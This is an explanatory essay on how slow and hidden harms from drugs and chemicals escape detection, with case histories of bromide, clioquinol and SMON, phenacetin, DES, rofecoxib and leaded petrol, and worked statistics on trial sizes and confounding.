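Some doctors used the effect on purpose. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) reports a talk by A. Pierce Clark of New York on a low-salt diet that Toulouse and Richet had introduced in 1899. Clark said the diet halved both the dose a patient needed and the chance of poisoning. The smaller dose is plausible, but the lower risk is doubtful because poisoning depends on the level of bromide in the blood, and the diet was meant to let a smaller dose reach the same level.

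In a lecture to London doctors, *The Treatment of Epilepsy*, Turner (1910) also recommended the salt-free diet, and estimated that it allowed the daily dose to be cut from 60 grains to 40. Some colleagues thought the diet made bromism more likely, but Turner had not seen this happen. Turner used "saturation" to mean that bromide had replaced a third of the chloride in the blood, and claimed that patients on the diet reached this in three or four days. That cannot be right at the doses in the lecture, because four days at 60 grains a day would replace less than a tenth of the chloride in a 60-kilogram patient, even if none of the bromide left the body.

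A person can therefore take the same dose safely for a year and then be poisoned by it because they gave up salt or their kidneys began to fail.

### Bromide, kidney damage and dependence

Bromide itself accumulates in the body. A blood test can detect it. The level stops rising after about two months of daily use, and halves every 12 days once the person stops taking it. Voisin's patient, who left the Paris asylum 13 days after the staff stopped his bromide, would have lost about half of it by then.

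A painkiller can injure the kidneys without accumulating in the body. Phenacetin leaves the body quickly, yet it damaged the kidneys of many long-term users. If each dose destroys a little tissue that the kidney cannot replace, the damage adds up. Suppose each day's tablets destroy one in 20,000 of the kidney's remaining filtering units. A daily user would have lost less than 2% of the original filtering units after a year, about 17% after ten years and 42% after thirty. Unlike bromide levels, this loss does not plateau, and stopping the tablets does not restore the lost tissue.

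A blood test for the painkiller would detect only tablets taken recently. Tests of kidney function can reveal the damage, but sometimes only when it is advanced. Fantinati and colleagues mention another dog with bromism whose two standard kidney measures, creatinine and urea, were normal. Only a direct measurement of how fast its kidneys filtered blood showed that they were impaired.

The habit of use can also grow. In testimony that Forbes summarises, Charles Edwards, then head of the FDA, said there was some evidence that methapyrilene, an antihistamine in non-prescription sleeping aids, suppressed the phase of sleep in which people dream. When users stopped, that phase could come back more strongly for several nights, with nightmares. They might then start again, believing they needed the drug to sleep well.

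A blood test can show that someone has taken a sleeping aid, but not whether they depend on it. To find that out, a doctor has to ask about past attempts to stop, or observe one. Dependence also makes other slow harms worse, because people who cannot stop keep adding to the bromide in their blood or the damage to their kidneys.

### The argument from short tests

People often defend a familiar product by saying that short tests found no harm, so long use must be safe. Set out in full, the argument runs:

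1. People used the product in short tests, and nobody came to harm.
2. The tests included enough people to reveal any harm that short use causes.
3. Long use is a series of short uses, and the person starts each one in the same condition.
4. Therefore long use is safe.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and for some products they are. If a drug leaves the body overnight and does no lasting damage, its user starts afresh each morning.

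Bromide builds up in the body with daily use. On the first morning the body holds almost none, but on the 61st it holds more than 16 daily doses before the person takes another. A long-term user of a harmful painkiller starts the day with less kidney function than a new user, and a dependent person starts it with a stronger urge to take the next dose. Repeating a short test with more people does not reveal these effects, because they too start with no history of use. Tests of single chatbot replies also rely on the assumption that the user starts each time in the same condition, which tests of long conversations try to avoid.

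### How much a clean trial rules out

The claim that the tests were large enough also needs checking. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a simple formula for this, often called the rule of three. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. The formula works when n is above 30.

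A trial can miss a real risk if no one in it happens to be harmed. If each person's risk is p, the chance of this in a trial of n people is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the risk were higher than about 3/n, more than 95% of such trials would produce at least one case.

In the 1990s, regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on how many people should take a new medicine before approval if patients will use it for more than six months for a non-life-threatening condition. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) gives the numbers, and the final column below applies the rule of three to them.

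| People who take the medicine | Length of use | Highest risk compatible with no cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short use | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | 6 months | 1% to 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 year | 3% |
| No requirement | Several years | Unknown |

At a 3% risk, 30,000 of every million people who took a medicine for a year would be injured, and a trial of 100 people could still find no injuries. According to the guideline, trials before approval will not characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A trial of 100 people has only about a 10% chance of including a case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. If a case does occur, the investigators may not recognise that the drug caused it, because the longer studies often have no comparison group.

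Trials of this length would suit a drug like bromide. Six months is about 15 half-lives, so anyone taking it daily would reach their final level months before the trial ended. Fantinati and colleagues cite a review of 1,298 dogs treated with bromide for epilepsy, of which 31, or 2.4%, had bromism. If people on a new drug fell ill at the same rate, a trial of 100 people would have about a one in eleven chance of including no cases, while a trial of 300 would almost always include at least one. The participants would need to take realistic doses, and some would need to eat little salt or have weak kidneys, as some customers do.

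Enlarging a trial does not help it detect kidney failure that occurs only after the trial ends. Suppose that a painkiller causes kidney failure in one user in five, but never before the tenth year. A one-year trial would find no cases, whether it had 100 participants or 100,000. With 100,000, the rule of three would correctly put the first-year risk below 0.003%, but that limit would not apply to the tenth year. Investigators could look for early signs of kidney damage, but they would need a test sensitive enough to find them.

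The regulators justified the short periods by saying that most harmful reactions first appear, and are most frequent, within the first few months of treatment. That may well be true of known reactions, but doctors probably miss more of the late ones, which are harder to connect with a drug. The regulators also acknowledge in the guideline that information on timing is incomplete.

The guideline also calls for larger or longer trials in some cases. One is when there is reason to expect late harm, for example because of animal results, experience with a related drug, or the way the drug behaves in the body. A 12-day half-life might count as such a reason. Another is when the benefit is small, which would have applied to a sedative for everyday nervousness. The provision for late harm helps only when somebody already suspects a problem. The American version, the FDA's *The Extent of Population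 Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), also does not bind the agency.

Regulators in the United States and Japan required the one-year results before approval, while Europe allowed companies to submit them afterwards. Japan also accepted as few as 500 people in total, because it required companies to monitor patients once the drug was on sale. A compulsory ten-year trial would catch more slow harms, but it would keep every useful long-term medicine from patients for ten years.

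## Harms that look like the complaint being treated

When trials miss a slow harm, users and their doctors have to notice it themselves. They can easily misread it if it looks like the complaint people take the product to treat, as doctors did when they mistook bromism for insanity. Users then take more of the product, which worsens the harm and leads them to take still more.

1. A person takes a product for a complaint such as diarrhoea.
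2. After weeks or years of use, the product causes similar symptoms.
3. The person or their doctor concludes that the complaint has come back or got worse.
4. The person takes more of the product, which adds to the harm.

This loop can occur without anyone being careless. The conclusion in step 3 is usually a sensible guess, because complaints often come back and most medicines don't cause them. But it adds to the exposure of people who are already injured, and the doctor sees nothing surprising to report. The same loop could in principle arise with a chatbot that people use because they are lonely.

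### Two ways to blame a harmless product

In reverse causation, which also complicated the bromism surveys, the illness leads people to use the product. A man with an undiagnosed stomach tumour has indigestion and buys antacids, and a year later his doctor finds the tumour. Many patients with stomach tumours will therefore have taken antacids, even if antacids never cause tumours.

In confounding by indication, the condition that leads people to use a product also raises their risk of a later illness, which hasn't started yet. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 have high blood pressure, which gives some of them headaches and will damage the kidneys of 5% of the 1,000. Only 1% of the other 9,000 will develop kidney damage. A harmless painkiller is used by 600 of the people with high blood pressure and 900 of those without it. Kidney damage then affects 39 of the 1,500 users (2.6%)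 and 101 of the 8,500 non-users (1.2%), so the painkiller seems to double the risk. If investigators compare only people with high blood pressure, the difference disappears.

Several kinds of evidence help to tell these explanations apart.

| Evidence | The product causes the harm | Reverse causation | Confounding by indication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Use comes before the first sign | The first sign comes before use | Use comes before the first sign, but after the condition that prompted it |
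| Dose | Heavier users suffer more harm | Sicker people take more | People with worse complaints take more |
| Stopping sales | New cases fall | New cases continue | New cases continue |

A link between dose and harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three explanations predict one. An objective test, such as a urine test for the drug, can show who took the product but not why they fell ill. It often helps to find people who took the product for an unrelated reason, because reverse causation and confounding by indication cannot easily explain their illness.

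### Clioquinol and SMON

Around 1955, Japanese doctors began seeing patients with stomach pain and diarrhoea, followed by numbness that spread up from the soles of their feet. Some could no longer walk, and some went blind. Doctors later named the disease subacute myelo-optico-neuropathy, or SMON, because it damaged the spinal cord, the optic nerves and the nerves of the limbs. According to Suzuka Hospital's *SMONの基礎知識* ("Basic facts about SMON"), about 11,000 people developed it.

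The main cause turned out to be clioquinol, which a Swiss company had developed in 1899 as an antiseptic for wounds. Doctors later gave it by mouth for amoebic dysentery. From about 1955 Japanese makers also recommended it for ordinary diarrhoea, and promised that it was safe to take for long periods. In 1961 the recommended dose rose and Japan achieved universal health insurance.

The first case doctors presented at a medical meeting, in June 1958, was that of a 35-year-old office worker with ulcerative colitis. He had gone into hospital in May 1957, and by November his hands and feet were numb and burning. In January he moved to another hospital, where doctors treated his bowels with drugs including Entero-Vioform, a brand of clioquinol. He kept passing blood, and the numbness in his legs was severe. It is unclear whether he had taken clioquinol before the numbness began.

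His doctor, Kusui, wondered whether a diarrhoea medicine could damage the spinal cord, but reported finding no drug that the patients had in common. However, Katahira points out in *薬害スモンの教訓* ("Lessons of the SMON drug disaster") that another of Kusui's reports lists Entero-Vioform as a common factor.

Clioquinol could also cause bowel trouble. Suzuka Hospital estimates that about 95% of SMON patients had abdominal symptoms early on as part of the disease itself, and that in 70% these were at least moderate pain, bloating or constipation. Some doctors responded by giving more clioquinol, which may have made the disease more severe. In *Fifity years after the identification of the cause of SMON*, Kuru (2021) lists the complexity of these symptoms among the reasons the epidemic grew so large.

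The loop is clearest at a hospital in Yubara, a town in Okayama prefecture. Katahira recounts that a manufacturer wanted to promote clioquinol for the abdominal symptoms of SMON. The hospital's director tried it and reported that it worked, but then noticed that some patients were getting worse and stopped using it. After that, the hospital saw no new cases.

*湯原町における腹部症状を伴う脳脊髄炎症 (スモン) の疫学的研究 (第3報)* (Aoyama, Ohira and colleagues, 1970) compared SMON patients in Yubara with other residents. The patients had more bowel disease but usually took less medicine for it at home. The researchers suspected that the dangerous doses came from the hospital. If so, a survey of medicines taken at home would have missed them.

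#### Why doctors suspected a virus

SMON behaved like an infection in several ways. It broke out in particular towns, spread within families and hospital wards, peaked in summer and affected many medical staff. From 1964, one research group after another announced that it had found a virus. In 1966 a national newspaper reported that the disease was almost certainly contagious. Neighbours shunned patients, and Suzuka Hospital says that more than 500 patients killed themselves.

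Lenzer, a medical journalist, attributes some of the clusters to the loop. Relatives, doctors and nurses took clioquinol because they thought it would protect them from SMON, and some then developed the disease. They were not ill when they started taking the drug, so reverse causation cannot explain their cases.

Other facts counted against an infection. Patients often had no fever, their spinal fluid showed no inflammation, and very few were children. But clioquinol was hard to spot because 186 products contained it, according to Suzuka Hospital's English-language history. Lenzer reports that investigators noticed many patients had taken one of two medicines, but didn't realise that both were clioquinol under different brand names. They dismissed the link because two different drugs seemed unlikely to cause the same rare disease.

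#### The green crystals

Some patients had green tongues and green faeces. *Subacute Myelo-Optico-Neuropathy (SMON) and Chinoform* (Igata and Toyokura, 1971) describes how doctors found two patients in May 1970 whose green urine contained needle-like crystals. The chemist Zenzo Tamura identified the crystals as clioquinol (known in Japan as chinoform) and the green substance as its compound with iron. When the national research committee heard this in June, most members were disappointed that the crystals were only a common bowel medicine.

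The neurologist Tadao Tsubaki then examined the records of 171 patients at seven hospitals. When their nerve symptoms began, 97% were taking clioquinol, and no other drug was used by more than half. The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks because the committee's criteria for diagnosing SMON required abdominal symptoms, so nearly everyone diagnosed had a reason to take a bowel medicine. The comparison with other drugs and Tsubaki's finding that patients took clioquinol for long periods only on wards with many cases are more useful.

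Later figures for dose and timing suggest that cumulative exposure mattered. Patients who took 61 to 90 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day developed nerve symptoms after an average of 20 days, while those who took 11 to 20 milligrams developed them after an average of 80 days. Using the midpoint of each range, the daily doses differ almost fivefold, but the total doses taken before symptoms began are similar, at about 1.5 and 1.2 grams per kilogram.

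The government halted sales on 8 September 1970, and new cases fell sharply. Igata and Toyokura reported none in the Tokyo area afterwards. They also found that children's clinics rarely prescribed the drug, which would explain why so few children had SMON.

#### The case against clioquinol

Some doctors had evidence that didn't fit the view that clioquinol caused SMON. In *SMON患者と非SMON患者に対するChinoform剤投与状況の比較*, Shimada, Fukuhara and colleagues compared clioquinol use in patients with and without SMON at a hospital in Ibara, a town with one of the worst outbreaks. Of 115 SMON patients seen from 1968 to 1970, 42 had no record of clioquinol before their nerve symptoms. In 1969, 26 of 53 patients first received it after those symptoms began. If the dates are right, clioquinol cannot have caused these 26 cases, though it may have made them worse.

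The date of onset depends on what counts as the first sign. In an earlier analysis, the same researchers used the patient's first complaint of numbness and found that 24 of 113 patients (21%) had not taken clioquinol beforehand. In the later one, they also counted abnormal reflexes and a weakened sense of vibration, which a doctor could often detect before the patient felt numb. This moved some onset dates earlier, and the share rose to 37%, although the two groups of patients were not quite the same.

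Shimada and colleagues also found that new cases in 1969 fell two to four months before prescribing did. In 1970 doctors prescribed the drug about as often as in 1969, but there were only seven cases. Nationally, SMON affected an estimated 1 to 4% of people who took clioquinol. At the Ibara hospital, counting only patients who took the drug before their nerve symptoms, the rate was about 12% in 1968 and 1969, and 4% in 1970, so the earlier years look unusual rather than 1970. Because the hospital was at the centre of a famous outbreak, it may have attracted more patients with SMON and diagnosed it more readily. That may explain part of the high rate, but probably not the timing of the fall.

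The largest survey, Yamamoto and Nakae's *全国スモン患者のキノホルム剤服用状況調査成績* (1972), has similar gaps. It collected doctors' reports on 2,456 patients across Japan. In the six months before their nerve symptoms began, 75.1% had taken clioquinol and 14.6% had definitely not, while doctors were unsure about the rest. Among patients already under the reporting hospital's care when those symptoms began, 86.4% had taken it. Doctors probably knew more about these patients' medicines, so some of the apparent exceptions may be gaps in the records. Still, Suzuka Hospital's English history overstates the proportion when it says that all patients had taken the drug.

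Yamamoto and Nakae found that patients who had taken more clioquinol in total had more severe disease and worse eyesight, but only when the total included doses taken after the nerve symptoms began. The later doses may have injured these patients further, as the loop predicts, or doctors may have given more to those who were already worst affected. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it had no comparison group.

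Even so, clioquinol is by far the best explanation for most cases. If SMON had been an infection that led people to take a bowel medicine, new infections should have continued after the government halted sales in September 1970. Ibara's outbreak had already subsided, but elsewhere a virus would have had to disappear just as sales stopped. Animals given the drug also developed similar nerve damage. In March 1972 the research committee concluded that clioquinol had caused the disease in most patients. The rest probably included people with unrecorded doses and people with other nerve diseases.

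Cases abroad also make a purely Japanese infection less likely. *Neurotoxicity of halogenated hydroxyquinolines*, a review of cases outside Japan, describes patients with the same mixture of spinal, visual and nerve damage. It also describes children who had only optic nerve damage, many of whom had taken clioquinol for acrodermatitis enteropathica, a rare disorder that causes a severe rash. At a 1980 press conference in Geneva, critics accused the manufacturer, Ciba-Geigy, of still selling clioquinol in developing countries (New Internationalist, 1981).

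Some people never accepted the conclusion. The drug companies relied on the virus theory in court until the 1979 settlement, and an American researcher told Katahira that a former head of Japan's pharmaceutical bureau still considered the cause undecided.

The government acted 18 months before its committee reached a conclusion, so the action lag was negative. The acceptance lag was under two years if counted from Tsubaki's report in August 1970, but 37 years if counted from 1935, when an Argentine doctor described leg paralysis in a patient on clioquinol.

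### Mercury powders and pink disease

Parents in Britain and Australia used to give fretful babies teething powders that contained calomel, a mercury compound. Some babies developed pink disease (acrodynia). *Five Hundred Years of Mercury Exposure and Adaptation* lists its signs as flushed hands and feet, heavy sweating, a fast pulse, pain and limp muscles.

A baby in pain at the age when teeth come through looks like a teething baby, so a parent might well have given another dose of powder. But teething does not turn a baby's hands and feet pink or make its muscles go limp, so this cycle of pain and dosing is most plausible in the first days of the illness, before those signs were obvious.

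People worried about teething powders long before anyone connected them with pink disease. *On Teething of Infants*, an 1865 notice for dentists, recommends a book by Henry Hanks on mistakes in caring for teething babies and the dangers of the powders and of soothing syrups. The reviewer complained that physicians treated the subject as minor.

In the 1940s the American paediatrician Josef Warkany found mercury in the urine of children with pink disease. This was objective evidence of exposure, but it did not rule out reverse causation, because parents might have given teething powders containing mercury to babies who were already ill. Removing mercury from the powders was a better test, because babies went on teething but pink disease caused by the powders disappeared.

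Further evidence comes from Argentina, where pink disease reappeared among babies who had no teething powder but whose nappies had been treated with a mercury fungicide. Nobody chose those nappies because a baby was fretful, so neither reverse causation nor confounding by indication is a likely explanation. However, mercury does not always produce the disease. Pink disease did not appear in Japan's mass mercury poisonings, which is one reason *Five Hundred Years of Mercury Exposure and Adaptation* calls the link complex.

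### Phenacetin and kidney failure

Phenacetin was an ingredient of many popular headache powders, often together with caffeine. It fits this pattern less closely, because the kidney damage it caused usually produces no symptoms for years and does not feel like a headache. But the powders could still lead to headaches that people treated with more powder. Frequent use of painkillers can cause headaches, and so can stopping caffeine. Advanced kidney disease also raises blood pressure, which sometimes causes headaches.

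People who take painkillers every day may have illnesses that harm their kidneys, so confounding was a serious possibility. The factories where the powders were part of daily life are informative because some people there probably took them out of habit rather than because they were ill. *Case-control study on analgesics and nephropathy (SAN)* describes Swiss watch workers who could freely obtain phenacetin painkillers in bulk, and a factory at Huskvarna in Sweden where apprentices received sachets of the powder as tips for small services.

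According to *Analgesics use and ESRD in younger age*, early publications by the Swiss doctors Spühler, Dubach and Zollinger, together with the experience at Huskvarna, eventually persuaded doctors that phenacetin damaged the kidneys. In 1968, Dubach began a study of more than a thousand healthy working women. His team identified regular phenacetin users by urine tests rather than the women's memories, and followed users and non-users for about twenty years. Deaths from kidney and urinary disease were much more common among the users. Because the women were healthy at the start, these diseases are unlikely to have caused the phenacetin use, though the users could still have differed from the non-users in other ways.

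Almost every country banned phenacetin, though at different times. Many painkiller makers replaced it with other ingredients, and in the 1990s kidney specialists began to suspect that mixtures of paracetamol, aspirin and caffeine were also harmful. Regulators in Germany, Austria and Switzerland worked with the drug industry to choose a committee of scientists to review the evidence. The committee found no good reason to suspect that phenacetin-free mixtures increased the risk of kidney failure, but asked for new studies.

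The sceptics have a good argument. *Combined analgesics in (headache) pain therapy* cites three reviews that found no conclusive proof against the newer mixtures. According to one, earlier studies had taken little or no account of past phenacetin use. At the rate of damage assumed in the earlier kidney example, a woman who took phenacetin daily for 20 years and then switched to a harmless mixture would already have lost about 31% of her kidneys' filtering units. If her kidneys failed ten years later, investigators who asked only about recent painkillers would blame the mixture.

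Kidney disease from painkillers was once a common reason for dialysis in Australia, and it became much rarer after the country restricted sales of compound painkillers in 1979. The fall is good evidence that these mixtures had been doing harm. It cannot settle which ingredients were responsible, because the restriction covered mixtures with and without phenacetin, and makers had already been removing phenacetin. Younger patients provide a cleaner comparison because fewer of them ever took phenacetin.

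### What a randomised trial can settle

Doctors can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing at random who receives a drug. The groups then start out about equally ill on average, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the drug.

In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, hoping to prevent sudden death. Lenzer recounts that when a patient died suddenly, doctors blamed the heart disease. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that the drugs reduced extra beats, but patients taking them died more often than patients on a placebo. Lenzer says they died 3.6 times as often, but in the trial's report that figure is for deaths from abnormal heart rhythms.

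The trial worked because the deaths came soon enough for the researchers to count them. With phenacetin, they would have had to keep people on their assigned painkillers for decades.

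## Common illnesses and universal exposure: why counting cases can fail

The number of cases needed to reveal that a product is harmful depends mainly on how common the illness is among people who don't use it. In 1971, doctors traced a rare vaginal cancer to a hormone after seeing only eight patients. The painkiller rofecoxib caused heart attacks, which are common, and it probably injured tens of thousands of people before its maker withdrew it.

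### Eight patients with a rare cancer

From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage and other complications. According to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011), four trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that it worked. Its use declined but did not stop. In total, an estimated two to four million American women took it.

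In the late 1960s, Boston doctors treated a cluster of patients aged 15 to 22 for clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Vaginal cancer is rare at any age and usually affects women over 50. Arthur Herbst, who led the investigation, recalls in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that "none of us had heard of it in young people".

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, compared each of eight patients with four other young women born at about the same time in the same hospital. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the 32 other mothers had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the one mother who had taken it in each of those seven groups of five had a one in five chance of being the patient's mother. The chance of this happening in all seven groups was 1 in 78,125.

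This cancer was a signature illness, meaning one so rare without the product that a few cases point to the cause. Suppose a product causes an otherwise unknown illness in 1 in 1,000 users. By the rule of three, a group of 3,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and a doctor who sees it can tell that something is wrong without a comparison group. The risk of the DES cancer was similar, at about 1 in 750 exposed daughters according to the case report *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*.

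A signature illness does not shorten the latency. Doctors had been prescribing DES for some thirty years before the harm was recognised in 1971, partly because the daughters did not fall ill until at least their teens. Their own exposure ended at birth, so this was not a slow harm in the strict sense. A signature illness alone also does not identify the cause. SMON was a new disease too, and Japanese doctors spent years looking for a virus. The Boston doctors traced the daughters' illness to DES with the help of the patients' mothers, who knew which drugs they had taken.

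DES also caused infertility, a much more common harm than the cancer. *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* estimates that 33.3% of exposed daughters experienced infertility by age 45, against 15.5% of other women. That is about 18 extra cases in every 100 women, or more than 130 for each case of the cancer. But gynaecologists see infertile women all the time, so a few more would not have led anyone to suspect a drug their mothers had taken. Investigators could measure this harm because they already had a reason to follow the daughters after the cancer was discovered.

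### The arithmetic of a small rise

Suppose an illness strikes 1% of people a year, and a product raises this to 1.2%. A doctor with 100 patients on the product would expect six cases instead of five over five years, and could not notice the difference.

Investigators who compare users with non-users need this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the product and p₂ is the risk with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the product is harmless, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With risks of 1% and 1.2%, n is about 42,600.

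In a study of that size, investigators would expect 426 cases among non-users and 511 among users. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 31 cases in either direction, so a gap of 85 can usually be told apart from chance. With only 1,000 people per group, they would expect 10 cases among non-users and 12 among users. In about three in ten studies of this smaller size, the non-users would have more cases than the users.

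If a billion people used the product, it would cause two million extra cases a year. Users would have twelve million cases in total, ten million of which would have happened anyway, and examining the patients would not show which cases the product had caused.

The products in the next table all cause two million extra cases a year among a billion users. Only the background rate differs.

| Yearly risk without the product | Yearly risk with it | People needed to detect the harm |
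| --- | --- | --- |
| Practically zero | 0.2% | 1,500 users, for a 95% chance of one case |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 in each group |
| 1% | 1.2% | 42,600 in each group |
| 10% | 10.2% | 356,000 in each group |

Spontaneous reports do not solve this problem, even when analysed with disproportionality statistics, which compare the mix of illnesses reported for different drugs. A doctor has little reason to report a heart attack in a 70-year-old as a possible side effect.

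A larger rise is much easier to find. If the product doubled the risk from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough. Rofecoxib seems to have roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack, and its maker's trials included far more people than that.

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

The FDA approved rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx) in 1999. It relieved arthritis pain with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers, and about 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004.

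The first strong signal came from VIGOR, a trial published in 2000 in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. In the FDA's figures, heart attacks were five times as common on rofecoxib. The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial alone could not rule this out because nobody in it took a placebo. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain a fivefold difference. In 2004 a team led by Peter Jüni in Bern pooled 11 studies of naproxen and found that it prevented about 14%, which would make a drug with no effect on heart attacks look only 16% worse than naproxen.

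The withdrawal followed a different trial, which Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Merck was testing whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, and 2,586 people took either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Blood clots caused confirmed events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Ten people died in each group. Merck withdrew one of the world's best-selling drugs because of 20 extra patients with such events, an excess that only a trial could have revealed.

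Bresalier and colleagues found similar rates in the two groups for the first 18 months, which would make this a slow harm. The evidence for the delay is weak. Bresalier's team looked for it only after seeing the results, the trial had few events, and Jüni's team found about the same increase in risk in trials shorter than six months as in longer ones. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), also found the data compatible with an early rise in risk.

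#### When the risk was already visible

Jüni's team also asked whether anyone could have found the risk earlier. They took 18 trials of rofecoxib in people with arthritis or back pain and added up the heart attacks in the order the results first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal. By the end of 2000, the total was 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The team concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

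Merck could have answered that the result still depended on naproxen. In trials, heart attack risk was almost three times as high with rofecoxib as with naproxen, while it was about the same with rofecoxib as with a placebo. But the placebo trials had so few heart attacks that the true risk with rofecoxib could have been anywhere from a third of the placebo risk to three times that risk.

In 2009 a team led by Joseph Ross avoided this difficulty by pooling only placebo-controlled trials. They used Merck's data on 20,152 people in 30 trials, some of them unpublished, and counted deaths from any cause as well as heart attacks, strokes and other clots.

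| Data available by | Relative risk on rofecoxib | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

Testing the same data repeatedly as they accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm, so the borderline result of June 2001 would not be convincing alone. Together with VIGOR's fivefold difference, it justified a strong warning. By April 2002 the evidence was strong enough without VIGOR, and Merck continued to sell the drug for almost another two and a half years.

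US researchers used relative risks from trials to estimate in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Their own study of 1.4 million patients in California found that rofecoxib users had a risk only about a third higher than people who had stopped taking such painkillers, so the true toll may be well below that range. However, only 68 of the 8,143 patients with serious heart disease in that study were taking rofecoxib at the time.

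Trials also tend to recruit healthier people than those who later take the drug. In the trials Jüni's team pooled, the typical rate of heart attacks without rofecoxib was 1.45 per 1,000 people a year. Among rofecoxib users in a Tennessee programme for poorer patients, the rate was 11.6. If rofecoxib multiplied both rates by 2.24, Jüni's final estimate, it would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, but one for every 70 in Tennessee. So the trials had few heart attacks to count, while the drug did more damage in ordinary use.

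### When everyone is exposed

Studying more people solved the rofecoxib problem because investigators could compare those taking the drug with many similar people who were not. But Geoffrey Rose, a London epidemiologist, argued in 1985 that some causes stay hidden however many people investigators study.

Rose distinguished the question of why one person gets an illness and another does not from the question of why a whole population has so much of it. Comparing sick people with their healthy neighbours answers only the first question. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, such comparisons would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Doctors tend to ask the first question because their training gives priority to the individual patient, as Marmot points out in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper.

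Suppose all 10,000 people in a town drink water containing a poison. A thousand of them carry a gene that makes them sensitive to it, and 20% of these carriers fall ill, as do 1% of the other 9,000 people. That makes 290 cases, none of which would have occurred without the poison. Investigators who compare the sick with the healthy will find that the gene multiplies the risk by 20, but they won't detect the water's effect, because both groups drink the same amount.

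A few non-users are of limited help as a comparison group. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%, investigators need about 19,400 unexposed people, even with unlimited data on exposed people. If only two people in 1,000 are unexposed, investigators would have to survey nearly ten million people to find that many. People who avoid something almost everyone uses are also likely to be unusual in other ways.

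### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, American oil companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines knocking. The acute danger was soon obvious. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts at least 13 deaths among workers at the plants that made the additive, and more than 300 men who became psychotic. It was much harder to tell whether small amounts of lead from exhaust were harming everyone else.

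The makers stopped sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference, where Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the lead industry, promised that distribution would end if anyone showed "an actual hazard". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this promise put the burden of proof on the critics, while the industry paid for nearly all the research. In January 1926, a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer use might lead to chronic diseases "of a less obvious character" and asked for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service left further investigation to the industry.

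#### Normal, typical and natural

Kehoe measured lead in workers at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, and used colleagues who did not handle the additive as a comparison group. These colleagues also had lead in their blood, so he concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics objected that they worked in a contaminated plant. Kehoe then tested villagers outside Mexico City, found lead in them as well, and took this as confirmation. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes, and Kehoe himself had found lead in the dishes. Both comparison groups had been exposed to lead, so they could not show what a body without industrial lead was like.

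Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the problem while working out the age of the Earth. Lead from the surroundings kept contaminating the samples, so Patterson had to build an extremely clean laboratory to measure them accurately. In a 1965 paper, Patterson distinguished typical lead levels, which most people have, from natural levels, which people had before industry spread lead around, and pointed out that a typical level could still be harmful.

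Caltech's *Lead*, an article from October 1965, gives Patterson's estimates of how much lead a person absorbs each day.

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical in 1965 (micrograms a day) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |

The average American had about 25 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Kehoe had never seen lead poisoning in a young child whose blood level was below 80, so the average level looked safe to him. Patterson thought it was perhaps 100 times the natural level and called it "severe chronic lead insult".

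Patterson had no uncontaminated person to test in 1965, so he inferred the natural level of lead in blood from the amounts of similar metals in people and their environment. If anything, his estimate was too high. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives a pre-industrial level of about 0.016 micrograms per decilitre (100 millilitres) of blood, about 1/1,500 of the 1965 average.

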